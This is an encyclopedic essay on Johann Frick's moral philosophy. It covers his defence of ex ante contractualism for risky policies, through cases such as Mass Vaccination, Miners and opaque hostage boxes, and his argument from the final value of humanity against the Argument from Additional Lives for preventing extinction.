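# Johann Frick on ex ante contractualism, social risk and the value of humanity's survival

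## Contractualism, aggregation and the problem of risk

Johann Frick is a moral philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, which he joined from Princeton in July 2021 (Princeton University, *Faculty members submit resignations*, 2021). Much of his work is in population ethics, which deals with the creation of new people. That was also the subject of the Berkeley talk announced for September 2026 (Bay Area Science, *UC Berkeley Energy and Resources Group Seminar*, 2026). Two of his papers bear on the ethics of human extinction. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Frick asks how we can justify a policy to each person it affects when it will benefit most of them but will probably kill or injure a few. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he asks what moral reasons, if any, we have to ensure humanity's survival.

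The two papers can be read separately, but measures against extinction raise the questions that both address. Such measures use money and effort that could go to people now in need, and they usually reduce a risk only slightly. The 2015 paper provides a way to weigh that small reduction against a definite loss to a particular person. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which many people think is the worst thing about it. A philosopher who refuses to add up gains and losses across different people cannot simply point to the enormous number of lives that would be missing. The 2017 paper offers another reason to care about their absence.

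### Justification to each person

The 2015 paper works within the contractualism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). "Contractualism" can refer to any view that bases morality on agreement, but here it means only Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The agreement is hypothetical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* points out, the test is whether someone *could* reasonably reject a principle, so gratuitous cruelty is wrong even if nobody objects.

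Scanlon's parties know their own circumstances, and they take account of other people because they want to be able to justify their conduct to them. In the tradition that descends from Hobbes, by contrast, the parties bargain for their own advantage. John Rawls's parties select principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are.

To test a principle, we ask what each affected person could say against it and against the alternatives. A *complaint* is a person's objection to a principle or policy because of what it does, or fails to do, for that person. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two rules for comparing complaints. The "individualist restriction" admits only personal reasons, meaning reasons tied to a single individual's well-being, claims or status. Under the "greater burden principle", it is unreasonable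 to reject a principle for burdening you when every alternative would burden someone else much more. In simple cases where complaints depend only on burdens, we find the strongest single complaint against each option and choose the option for which that complaint is weakest.

Complaints can concern more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a principle that distributes benefits and burdens by race with one that distributes the same benefits and burdens at random. Someone who does badly under the racial principle can reject it because treating race as relevant fails to respect her as a person, even though the random principle would burden somebody equally. However, contractualists consider standpoints, meaning the reasons people in a certain position normally have for wanting or avoiding something, so they do not have to accommodate every individual's quirks.

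No one may appeal to the impersonal goodness of an outcome, so no one can complain about a policy just because the alternative would make the world better overall. Scanlon does not conclude that impersonal values are unreal or unimportant. His theory covers only what we owe to one another, and he accepts that morality has other parts.

### The ban on adding up

*Aggregation* means adding up benefits or harms to different people, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Rüger (2018) illustrates the issue in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with a case called Death versus Headaches, in which we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache each.

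Utilitarians hold that we should do whatever produces the greatest expected sum of well-being, so their answer depends on how many headaches there are. Suppose that death would deprive Ann of a million times as much well-being as a headache would deprive one sufferer of. A utilitarian would then save Ann if there were fewer than a million headaches, be indifferent if there were exactly a million, and let her die if there were more. A larger ratio would only raise the number of headaches needed to outweigh her death.

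For a contractualist, no number of headaches can outweigh Ann's death. Her complaint against being left to die is far stronger than anyone's complaint against a headache, and because contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, it makes no difference whether one person or ten million would have a headache. The underlying idea is what Rawls called "the separateness of persons", since nobody suffers the sum of the headaches. Contractualists object only to adding up harms across different people, so they can accept one person's choice to bear a small pain now to avoid a larger one later in her own life.

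The ban on aggregation has awkward results in other cases too. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia draws from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown. None of the five can strengthen her complaint by adding that four others will die too, because their deaths do not happen to her. Strict pairwise comparison therefore seems to end in a tie, which the lifeguard might have to settle by tossing a coin. Many contractualists want to say that the lifeguard should save the five. Some argue that the claims of one swimmer on each rock cancel out, leaving four claims that would count for nothing if the lifeguard tossed a coin.

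Derek Parfit raised harder cases. In one, Blue and a great many other people will all die at 30 unless we act. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, Blue included, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second policy, while each of the others would lose only five under the first, so the individualist restriction appears to favour saving Blue until 70 even if there are a million others. Parfit thought this clearly false and proposed dropping the restriction. Its defenders may accept the verdict or look for another way to avoid it, but they are reluctant to give up the restriction, which they regard as the main thing that keeps contractualism from being as demanding as utilitarianism. As the subtitle of Frick's 2015 paper, "How to count the numbers without aggregating", indicates, he wants to keep the restriction and still let numbers matter.

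### Why risk is a problem

All these cases stipulate what will happen to whom, but in ordinary life we seldom know this in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses driving as an example. Bob lives in a large city and benefits greatly from cars. He drives to work and out of town at weekends, and he buys goods that reach the shops by road. One morning, a car hits and kills him while he is walking his dog. The driver was neither speeding nor drunk. With millions of people on the roads, such faultless accidents are bound to happen from time to time.

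Bob loses more by dying than he ever gained from driving, so he would have been better off in a city without cars. That seems to give him a complaint against any principle that permits driving. Everyone else can complain that a ban would inconvenience them, but no amount of inconvenience to others can outweigh a death. Driving therefore seems wrong, as does almost any other useful activity, since nearly all of them will kill someone across a large population and over whole lifetimes.

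It is easy to underestimate how quickly small risks to individuals add up to a near certainty that someone will be harmed. Endörfer discusses air travel, which exposes people who live under flight paths to falling debris, and supposes that each of ten million residents has a one in a million lifetime risk of being injured by it. The expected number of victims is ten. If the risks are independent, the probability that nobody is injured is about one in 22,000.

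Utilitarians can weigh the expected deaths from driving against the benefits to everyone else, and permit it if the benefits are greater. Contractualists reject this kind of aggregation. They could limit their theory to harms that are certain and leave risk to the utilitarians, but then it would apply to hardly anything people do. Or they could accept that risky activities are wrong, but nobody could live by such a morality. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, thinks contractualists have no good solution. On her view, principles that refuse to aggregate are workable only in a few unusual cases at the margins of social life. Applied to ordinary conduct, they would forbid all action, and any workable rule for such conduct must aggregate.

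### Before the outcome or after it

Most contractualists have looked for the answer in how complaints are measured. They ask whether our justification of driving should address Bob as someone with a small chance of dying in an accident or as someone whom an accident will kill.

*Ex post contractualism* is the view that the harms people will suffer in the outcome determine the strength of their complaints, whoever those people turn out to be. We assess these complaints in advance. If we can foresee that someone will die, we credit that person with a full-strength complaint against death, even though nobody can yet name her. Scanlon took this position in 1998.

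*Ex ante contractualism* is the view that the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before the outcome is known, so a harm counts for less the less likely it is. Suppose a fatal car accident would take forty years from Bob's life and his lifetime risk of one is 1 in 10,000. A victim's ex post complaint is about losing forty years, whereas Bob's ex ante complaint is about forty years multiplied by 1/10,000, or roughly a day and a half. He also gains a lifetime of travel by car, so ex ante he has good reason to accept driving for his own sake, and no one has to add his gains to anybody else's.

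Endörfer's air-travel case shows that the ex ante view does not require everyone to gain. He supposes that the people under the flight path never fly, so they bear the risk and get nothing for it. Each of them has some complaint against permitting flights, but a severe injury discounted by its one-in-a-million probability is a smaller burden than a would-be passenger's certain loss of air travel. Ex ante contractualists compare individual complaints in pairs, so they can permit flying. Ex post contractualists compare the loss of air travel with a severe injury that is not discounted, and the injury is the greater burden.

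Endörfer holds that the ex post view counts a harm in full only once we can foresee at least one victim. He puts this threshold at a risk of about 1 in *n* for each of *n* people, which makes the expected number of victims one. He also describes it as the point where at least one victim is nearly certain, but this is not quite right. If the risks are independent and the population is large, the probability of at least one victim is then about 63 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each person's risk must be about 3 in *n*. The difference hardly matters for driving in a large city, but it does for dangers that may well harm no one.

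James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma. If contractualists allow ex post objections, they will struggle to justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which aggregates. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the second worry more precise by noting that, where everyone faces the same pattern of risks and benefits, the policy with the best prospects for each person will also tend to have the highest expected total.

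In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon departs from his earlier work and argues that we should sometimes take the risk of harm into account ex ante. Because he says only "sometimes", his position leaves room for a mixed view. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article, which was published two years later. Contractualists still disagree on the question. Frick defends the ex ante view, while Rüger concludes that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post view.

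### Extinction and the long-term future

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Frick's argument is about extinction. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the very long-run future should be a priority or, on the strong version, the main priority. People outside philosophy already give such advice. Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, quotes the organisation 80,000 Hours as suggesting that people who want to help others in general should chiefly try to ensure "that the future goes well in the long-term".

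The case for such a priority usually rests on aggregation. The deaths that extinction would involve cannot justify it alone, because billions of people are going to die in any event. As Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the difference seems to be that if humanity continues, others will survive them. On one common account, which Mogensen associates with Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among others, this matters because so many flourishing lives could still lie ahead. If the future would otherwise contain a hundred trillion lives, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million adds a hundred million lives in expectation, far more than most projects for people now alive could save. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by a vast total, which is reached by adding up benefits to different people, most of whom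 will never exist if the project fails. Not every argument for safeguarding the future is purely aggregative. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found that Ord's own reasons mix classical utilitarian considerations with others based on "ideal goods".

Other philosophers start from the value of humanity itself. A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Someone who thinks a great painting or an animal species would be worth preserving even if nobody profited from it ascribes final value to it, but need not think the world should contain as many paintings or animals as possible. Mogensen groups Frick with G. A. Cohen among those who stress conserving valuable things that already exist and who count humanity as one of them.

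## Frick's case for judging risks by each person's prospects

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination, which Rüger sets out in detail. A virus will kill one million children unless we act, and we can produce only one of three vaccines.

| | What it does | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child, but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
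| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed, but cannot work for 1,000 known children because of their genes | Certain death | Death |

Frick calls the children who would die under Vaccine 2 "luckless" and those who would die under Vaccine 3 "doomed". We should expect about 1,000 deaths in either case, and the chance that no child dies under Vaccine 2 is practically zero. Ex post contractualists therefore prefer Vaccine 1 to both others and regard Vaccines 2 and 3 as nearly equivalent. On Frick's ex ante view, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 is worst.

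Frick thinks the ex post view misses the difference between Vaccine 2, where "we know that someone will die", and Vaccine 3, where "there is someone whom we know will die". With Vaccine 2, we can say of any particular child only that she will very probably live. With Vaccine 3, we would have to justify our choice to a child whom it could not possibly help.

### From one child to a million

The main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child, Ann. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to life with one paralysed leg, and 0 to death. Vaccine 1 is certain to leave Ann with a paralysed leg, which has a value of 8. Vaccine 2 gives her a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so its expected value is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would therefore give her Vaccine 2. It would be better for her as long as life with a paralysed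 leg had a value below 9.99.

The comparison comes out the same way for each child if we add a second in the same position, then a third, and so on up to a million. Whoever dies, we can say that we did what was best for that child given what we knew, just as we would have done if there had been no other children, whereas we cannot say this to anyone if we choose Vaccine 1.

The general form of this point is the *ex ante Pareto principle*, according to which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does. Applying the principle never requires weighing one child's gain against another's loss, so contractualists can apparently accept it without aggregating. Rüger ultimately rejects the principle, but admits to finding the argument "very seductive".

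Defenders of the ex post view answer that it does not matter who the victim turns out to be, so our not knowing this is no reason to discount her complaint. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, traces this reply to Sophia Reibetanz Moreau.

Frick responds with the case of a child who faces the choice alone. If she takes Vaccine 2 and it fails, she has no grounds for complaint, since it was the sensible choice. It would be odd if another child, given the same vaccine at the same odds, had a strong complaint merely because so many others received it that it was bound to fail someone. Frick suspects that ex post contractualists are aggregating after all, by combining the complaints of different children across the possible outcomes in which each of them dies, rather than by adding up complaints within one outcome.

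Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, makes this charge more precise. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the draw will kill anyone who holds the winning ticket. We can either stop the lottery or spare another 99 million people a broken finger. On the ex post view we should stop the lottery, because someone will almost certainly die if we don't. If only one person held a ticket, we could surely prevent the broken fingers instead, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Yet each ticket-holder faces the same risk in both cases. On the ex post view, the force of one person's claim must therefore depend on how many others hold tickets, which seems to violate the separateness of persons.

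*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes a case with a similar oddity. Polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each resident a one in forty million risk of death. Across forty million people, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. In Santa Barbara County, with some 450,000 residents, it is slightly over 1 per cent. On the ex post view, it could therefore be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for small counties to use it one by one, although every resident faces the same risk either way.

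### When interests conflict

The ex ante Pareto principle applies only when one option is best for everybody. This is a serious limit because, as Steuwer notes, the benefits of most large-scale risks are widespread but not universal. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* goes further and argues that ex ante contractualism works only for a small set of stylised cases. However, Frick applies ex ante contractualism to conflicts of interest by comparing individual prospects.

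In a case called Miners, a collapse has trapped a miner, Jones, who will die unless we pay for a costly rescue. The same money could instead fund safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of the 100 other miners. We would expect this work to save two lives (100 × 0.02).

Frick would rescue Jones. If the choice were between saving Jones from certain death and cutting one colleague's risk by two percentage points, Jones would clearly have the stronger claim. Each of the 100 workers has the same claim as that colleague, and contractualists may not add the workers' claims together, so Jones's claim remains the strongest. Frick thinks the ex post view leads to the opposite answer, because anyone who dies in a later accident loses as much as Jones would. The strongest complaints on each side are therefore equal, and Scanlon allows the number of people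 on each side to break ties.

Rüger doubts that ex post contractualists must abandon Jones. Two is only the expected number of lives saved. The chance of saving at least two is about 60 per cent, and ex post contractualists need not treat saving two as certain.

Jones is a known person in danger, so his is an *identified life*. The two expected victims are *statistical lives*, because we expect deaths in the group but no one knows whose. Many people care more about identified lives, and philosophers often regard this as a bias. Frick defends giving identified lives some priority, without appealing to our sympathies. As Rüger observes, though, the argument favours Jones because he has the strongest claim, so it gives no reason to favour people merely because they are identified.

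The argument also seems to prove too much. Suppose 1,000 other people work at the mine, so that the safety work would save twenty lives in expectation. No worker's claim is stronger than before, so the ex ante view still implies that we should rescue Jones. Frick concedes that the view "goes too far" here. We should let Jones die once expected deaths reach some number, which could be more or fewer than twenty.

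To reach that conclusion, Frick proposes "scaling back the ambitions of contractualism as a moral theory". He treats what we can justify to each person as only one source of moral reasons. Another is concern for people's well-being, which counts against rescuing Jones because many more people would die if we did. Such reasons can outweigh Jones's claim. Scanlon allowed other principles only outside what we owe to one another, whereas Frick also allows them within it.

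Rüger calls this move ad hoc, because a theory is hard to test if its defenders can appeal to something outside it whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. Francis objects that the contractualist part of the theory may be unnecessary. As Frick recognises, the added concern for well-being must not allow enough headaches to outweigh a death. But if we can find a principle that avoids this result and still handles large losses of life, that principle may be enough without contractualism. This does not quite follow. In the original Miners case, such a principle would presumably favour saving two expected lives over one, so anyone who agrees with Frick about rescuing Jones still needs the contractualist reason.

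Steuwer, who defends a different ex ante view, offers some support against the charge of arbitrariness. Most philosophers who believe in rights think a right can give way when respecting it would be catastrophic. A similar threshold for contractualist claims is no more suspect, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies.

### Does aggregation return?

In Rüger's main counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages, each in a separate glass box. One box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. If we refuse to decide which to shoot at, everyone dies. We can tell the villain to shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the 25 others. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but debris would permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

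If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds will spare her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. The first option gives every hostage the better prospect, so on Frick's view we should have the person in the ordinary box killed.

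Rüger thinks this looks like the aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. Adding heavy boxes makes nobody's injury worse, yet the number of boxes determines whether someone dies. On Rüger's figures, the two options are equally good for each hostage when there are exactly twenty heavy boxes, and the killing is better when there are more. A utilitarian would switch sides at the same point, because twenty losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10.

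Frick describes the ex ante view as "counting the numbers without aggregating". The number of boxes affects each hostage's own odds, so each has her own reason to prefer the first option, and we need not add up anyone's injuries. This is a fair answer to the charge of aggregation, but it does not explain why opaque walls should make it right to sacrifice someone we would otherwise have saved. Frick's other moral principles do not help either, since total well-being also favours the killing.

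Frick accepts that ignorance can make a moral difference. He would allow us to use a vaccine that is certain to fail some children if only a very expensive test could identify them, because we can tell each child that it will very probably help her and there are limits to what we must spend on finding out more. In Rüger's variation, we have already tested everyone but have lost the records. If we recovered them after choosing this vaccine, Frick's view would imply that we could no longer use it, although we could switch to another that would fail a different thousand children, whom we could not identify. Rüger thinks switching would be a pointless second lottery.

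### Harmful procedures and objective risk

Another worry concerns procedures that improve everyone's prospects by sacrificing a few people. For example, a rule might select a small number of people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether or not they agree. The rule could be in everyone's interest beforehand, because the research might benefit us all and each of us would probably escape selection. Suikkanen explains that this was why Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view.

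Frick responds with a "decomposition test", which requires each voluntary act in a procedure to be justifiable to every person when someone performs it. Drawing lots to choose the subject of an experiment may pass, but experimenting on the loser against their will does not. Vaccine 2 passes because, once we have given it, nobody has to do anything further to the unlucky children. But if the test can rule out a procedure that would improve everyone's prospects, then the ex ante Pareto principle holds for single acts but not for whole procedures.

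Steuwer shows that ignorance also creates a problem for the decomposition test. According to a story that may not be true, pilots at an Allied air base in the Second World War had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the plan was rejected. The decomposition test can explain why, since after the draw the commanders would be sending identified pilots to certain death. But suppose that all the pilots board planes and nobody knows which planes lack the fuel to return. When the order to fly comes, each pilot still has an even chance of survival as far as anyone knows, so Frick's view might permit this version of the plan, which Steuwer finds just as objectionable.

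Steuwer's solution is to keep the ex ante view but base it on *objective* risk, meaning chance that exists in the world and not just in our uncertainty about it. In one example, the authorities can avert a disaster in two ways. In the first, a man in Florida loses his leg, and in the second, exactly one of forty million Californians dies. If the victim will be the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, that person is certain to die if the authorities choose the second way, and so has an undiscounted complaint even though no one knows who it is. If a truly random device will pick the victim, no Californian faces more than a one in forty million risk, so each has only a weak complaint. Contractualism concerns what is justifiable to people, whether or not we can name them. It already counts complaints that nobody voices, and Steuwer sees no reason why it should not also disregard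 our ignorance of who people are.

This would let us spare the person in the opaque box, who is already there. But it makes our choice of vaccine depend on a biological detail. If Vaccine 2 fails because of random mutations, we may use it, whereas if it fails because of undetected genes, some of the children are already doomed. Steuwer accepts this consequence, but Frick rejects the distinction and treats all the probabilities in these cases as measures of what we know.

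Objective risk may not exist, since the laws of physics may settle everything in advance. Steuwer replies that a coin toss can still be a matter of chance at the level at which people make choices, even if the movements of particles fix the result.

### Rival accounts based on outcomes

In *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), Rüger develops an ex post alternative. For each option, we consider every possible outcome, find the strongest complaint anyone would have, and weight that complaint by the outcome's probability. We then choose the option whose expected strongest complaint is weakest. In Mass Vaccination this favours Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 2, because Vaccine 2 would almost certainly leave someone with a complaint about dying. Rüger admits that such verdicts go against what everyone affected would rationally want beforehand.

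The ex ante view has an equally awkward result in a case from Joe Horton. A villain will either cut off one known captive's hand or kill ten people picked at random from ten billion. Each of the ten billion faces a one in a billion risk of death, which is a weaker complaint than the certain loss of a hand, so the ex ante view favours the ten killings. Yet whichever ten people the villain picked, a contractualist who knew who they were would prefer the loss of the hand.

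Frick can avoid this verdict by appealing to the greater loss of life, as Rüger acknowledges. But an ex post contractualist can likewise choose Vaccine 2 in Mass Vaccination because a million paralysed legs are a greater total loss than a thousand deaths. Once both sides use other moral principles, they can agree about what to do in many of these cases, though for different reasons. Frick can still tell the family of a child who died that Vaccine 2 was justifiable to her, while the ex post contractualist has to tell them that the interests of others outweighed her complaint.

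Suikkanen tries to avoid relying on outside principles by proposing a hybrid view, on which people complain from the standpoint of the outcome but can object to the risks they faced as well as the harms they suffered. A child whom Vaccine 1 paralyses can object to the paralysis and to having faced it as a certainty, while a child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to dying and to having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of death. If risks carry enough weight, the paralysed child's combined complaint is stronger, and we should choose Vaccine 2.

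In Miners, Jones can add that he was unable to rely on other people's help, which breaks the tie. With a million other workers, the safety work would save 20,000 lives. Each of the 20,000 could then object to having lived under a rule that made such deaths much more likely, and Suikkanen thinks this could outweigh Jones's objections. But Suikkanen leaves the weights open and points out that some version of the view will fit whatever verdicts we find plausible. The view's success with these cases is therefore weak evidence for it. Counting both the paralysis and its certainty also looks like counting one harm twice.

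Endörfer objects to what the ex ante view implies about our duties to victims after they are harmed. In his air-travel case, a farmer called Jeb loses an arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. Jeb's risk beforehand was one in a million, so a promise of $500,000 if he was hit would have had an expected value of 50 cents. The ex ante view therefore seems to let us pay everyone under the flight paths a dollar in advance and then owe Jeb nothing, which Endörfer considers callous.

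Pointing out that people are fearful or risk-averse does not help much, because a somewhat larger advance payment would compensate for that too. Ex ante contractualists can also say that we have a duty to help injured people. Endörfer replies that if the duty is modest, Jeb remains far worse off than he needs to be. If it is generous enough to make up for his injury, the ex post view can permit air travel too, so the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive.

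Frick's decomposition test suggests a further reply, which treats refusing to help Jeb after the accident as a separate act. By then his loss is certain, while the cost of compensating him, divided among many people, is small for each. He could reasonably object to the refusal, whatever his earlier prospects. Endörfer could still say that the ex post view also permits flying if those harmed are compensated, but this applies only to harms that money can make good. If the debris kills people, Endörfer's view forbids air travel unless a ban would lead to more harms of comparable seriousness. He accepts that this is demanding, but argues that it is necessary to avoid knowingly exposing others to irreversible harm for lesser benefits.

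## Why humanity's survival matters, on Frick's account

If humanity died out because everyone stopped having children, the last generation might have complaints, but the generations that never came would have none, because only people who exist can have complaints. Many people would still think that something terrible had happened. In the 2017 paper, Frick explains this by arguing that humanity is valuable in itself. He rejects the popular explanation that extinction would rule out a vast number of happy lives.

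### The Argument from Additional Lives

Frick calls the popular explanation the Argument from Additional Lives. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Each additional happy life, meaning a life worth living, makes the world better, other things being equal.
2. If humanity survives, there will be many more happy lives than if it soon dies out.
3. We have moral reason to make the world better.

It follows that we have moral reason to ensure humanity's survival, and the numbers involved suggest that the reason is very strong.

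Premise 2 is a forecast and could be wrong, but Frick's objection is to premise 1. If premise 1 were true, survival would matter only as a way for more people to live. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that it would then be no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and die out than for the same number to live over a far longer period. We would also have the same kind of reason to enlarge today's population as to prevent extinction, yet people who fear extinction rarely call for a larger population.

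Frick instead accepts the *Intuition of Neutrality*, the belief that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world, in itself, neither better nor worse. The words "in itself" exclude effects on others, since a new child may delight its parents or strain a village's water supply. Neutrality does not extend to people whose lives would be miserable, whom we seem to have reason not to create. Philosophers call the combination of these two ideas the procreation asymmetry.

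Frick defends neutrality by arguing that a person's well-being has value on condition that the person exists. He compares this with keeping promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Likewise, if a person is going to exist, it matters that her life goes well, but this gives us no reason to create her. The comparison also covers the other half of the asymmetry, since creating someone bound to be miserable is like making a promise you know you will break.

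This line of thought runs through much of Frick's work. He defended the asymmetry in his doctoral dissertation, *‘Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People’* (2014), which Scanlon and Frances Kamm supervised. In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), he argues that earlier explanations of it failed because they assumed that well-being is something to "promote". His theory in that paper also aims to handle Parfit's non-identity problem, in which we create a person with a worse life when we could have created someone else with a better one. This seems wrong, although nobody ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

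Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's theory more plausible than its predecessors but still have reservations. *Against conditional beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern the bearers of value. A simpler worry concerns the comparison with promises. A happy life seems good for the person who lives it, whereas keeping a promise may only discharge a debt. The comparison shows that conditional value is a familiar idea, but a defender of premise 1 can deny that the value of well-being is conditional.

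### Is neutrality greedy?

The best-known objection to neutrality comes from Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005). Mogensen illustrates it with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Afryea has a well-being of 5, and we could add Beom-seok with a well-being of either 5 or 6. If "neutral" meant that each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two larger populations would be equally good. But the one where Beom-seok has 6 is surely better, because he is better off and Afryea is no worse off. Neutrality must therefore mean that the larger population is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the smaller.

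This looser meaning has the strange consequence that adding a person can cancel out a harm to someone else. Suppose Afryea is the only person, with a well-being of 5. By neutrality, adding Beom-seok at 1 does not make the world worse. It would be better for both to have 4 than for Afryea to have 5 and Beom-seok 1, since the total is higher and they are equal. So a world where both have 4 cannot be worse than Afryea alone either. Yet in that world Afryea has lost a unit of well-being, which is bad, and the only other difference is that Beom-seok exists, which is supposedly neutral. Broome calls such neutrality greedy, because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them". Part of the appeal of neutrality was that it would let us ignore changes in population when we choose policies, but we cannot ignore them if they can cancel out harms to other people.

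The objection assumes that a bad change combined with a neutral one is bad overall, and that a good change combined with a neutral one is good overall. Frick's strongest reply is that anyone who accepts neutrality has independent reasons to reject this assumption. He starts with a population of three people.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | Does not exist |
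| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Moving from A to C takes one unit of well-being from the third person, which is bad, and adds a fourth person, which is neutral. On Broome's principle, C is therefore worse than A. Moving from A to D also takes one unit from the third person, but it gives the second person two, which is an improvement overall. Adding the fourth person is again neutral, so D is better than A and therefore better than C. But C and D contain the same levels of well-being (2, 3, 4 and 4) in a different order, and an impartial observer should not care who has which level.

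Neutrality, Broome's principle and impartiality therefore cannot all be true. Frick gives up the principle, but Broome can keep it and give up neutrality instead. The example therefore does not settle the dispute, and Frick does not claim to have proved neutrality. He has shown, however, that its defenders need not treat greediness as a fatal problem. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, likewise argues that the intuition survives Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly.

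Frick later gave another answer, in work from 2022 that Mogensen discusses. He holds that which of two outcomes is better can depend on what else we could choose. If our only options are Afryea alone at 5 and both people at 4, Afryea alone is better, as Broome's critics of greedy neutrality would want. The argument against this verdict relied on the outcome in which Beom-seok has 1. Frick replies that if we could have given both people 4, leaving Beom-seok with 1 would be unjust, which makes that outcome worse than Afryea alone. Mogensen objects that the outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing them. There would then be no injustice to appeal to, and it would be odd if both having 4 were worse than Afryea alone only when the choice was ours.

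### Valuing humanity for its own sake

If neutrality is true, we need some other reason to prevent extinction, and Frick offers one in the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity. He asks readers to grant that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders, works of art and cultures are. In support, he points to humanity's capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history.

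Frick next links valuing a thing with wanting to preserve it. He draws on Samuel Scheffler, who finds it hard to make sense of people who value things but in general see no reason to sustain them into the future, and on G. A. Cohen, whose conservatism gives us reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. If humanity has final value, responding to it properly includes being disposed to ensure its survival. So each generation has a reason to sustain humanity. This reason is defeasible, meaning that other considerations can outweigh or cancel it. Frick thinks they presumably would if our descendants' lives were not going to be worth living.

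Some readers may doubt that humanity is worth conserving. Mogensen notes that Cohen wanted to conserve what is valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions that have some good features. Humans are capable of great evil and of ignoring it. Robert Nozick thought that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Conservatism can also count against conserving humanity, because we are destroying many other valuable things. Over the last 500 years, extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as the rates that produced the five great mass extinctions.

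This evidence makes the premise that humanity has final value easier to dispute than the comparison with a great painting suggests, since a painting harms nobody. It does not show that the premise is false, because a species that can recognise the wrong it has done, and sometimes stop, has the sensitivity to moral reasons that Frick values.

### Longer without being larger

If humanity has final value, it may seem that more of it should be better, which would bring back premise 1 in another form. James Lenman raises a related problem. We can be glad that there are white rhinos without thinking that each extra one improves the world. But if it does not matter how many there are at one time, why should it matter how long they go on existing, given that they will die out eventually anyway? The same question arises for jazz. It is good that people play jazz, but it does not follow that more jazz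 would be better, and a longer history of jazz looks like another way of having more of it.

Frick replies that we can cherish, protect, respect or savour a thing with final value, responses "which do not commit one to wanting to have more instances of it". Someone who loves jazz wants the music to live on, but may not care how many bands are playing tonight. Conservationists trying to save the white rhino need not regret that a secure population is not twice as large. Similarly, we can want humanity to continue without wanting more people at any one time. Numbers still matter indirectly, because a tiny population is fragile. Frick adds that our reason is to keep humanity flourishing, not just to see that it "grimly soldiers on". This reason could count against a very large population as well as a very small one.

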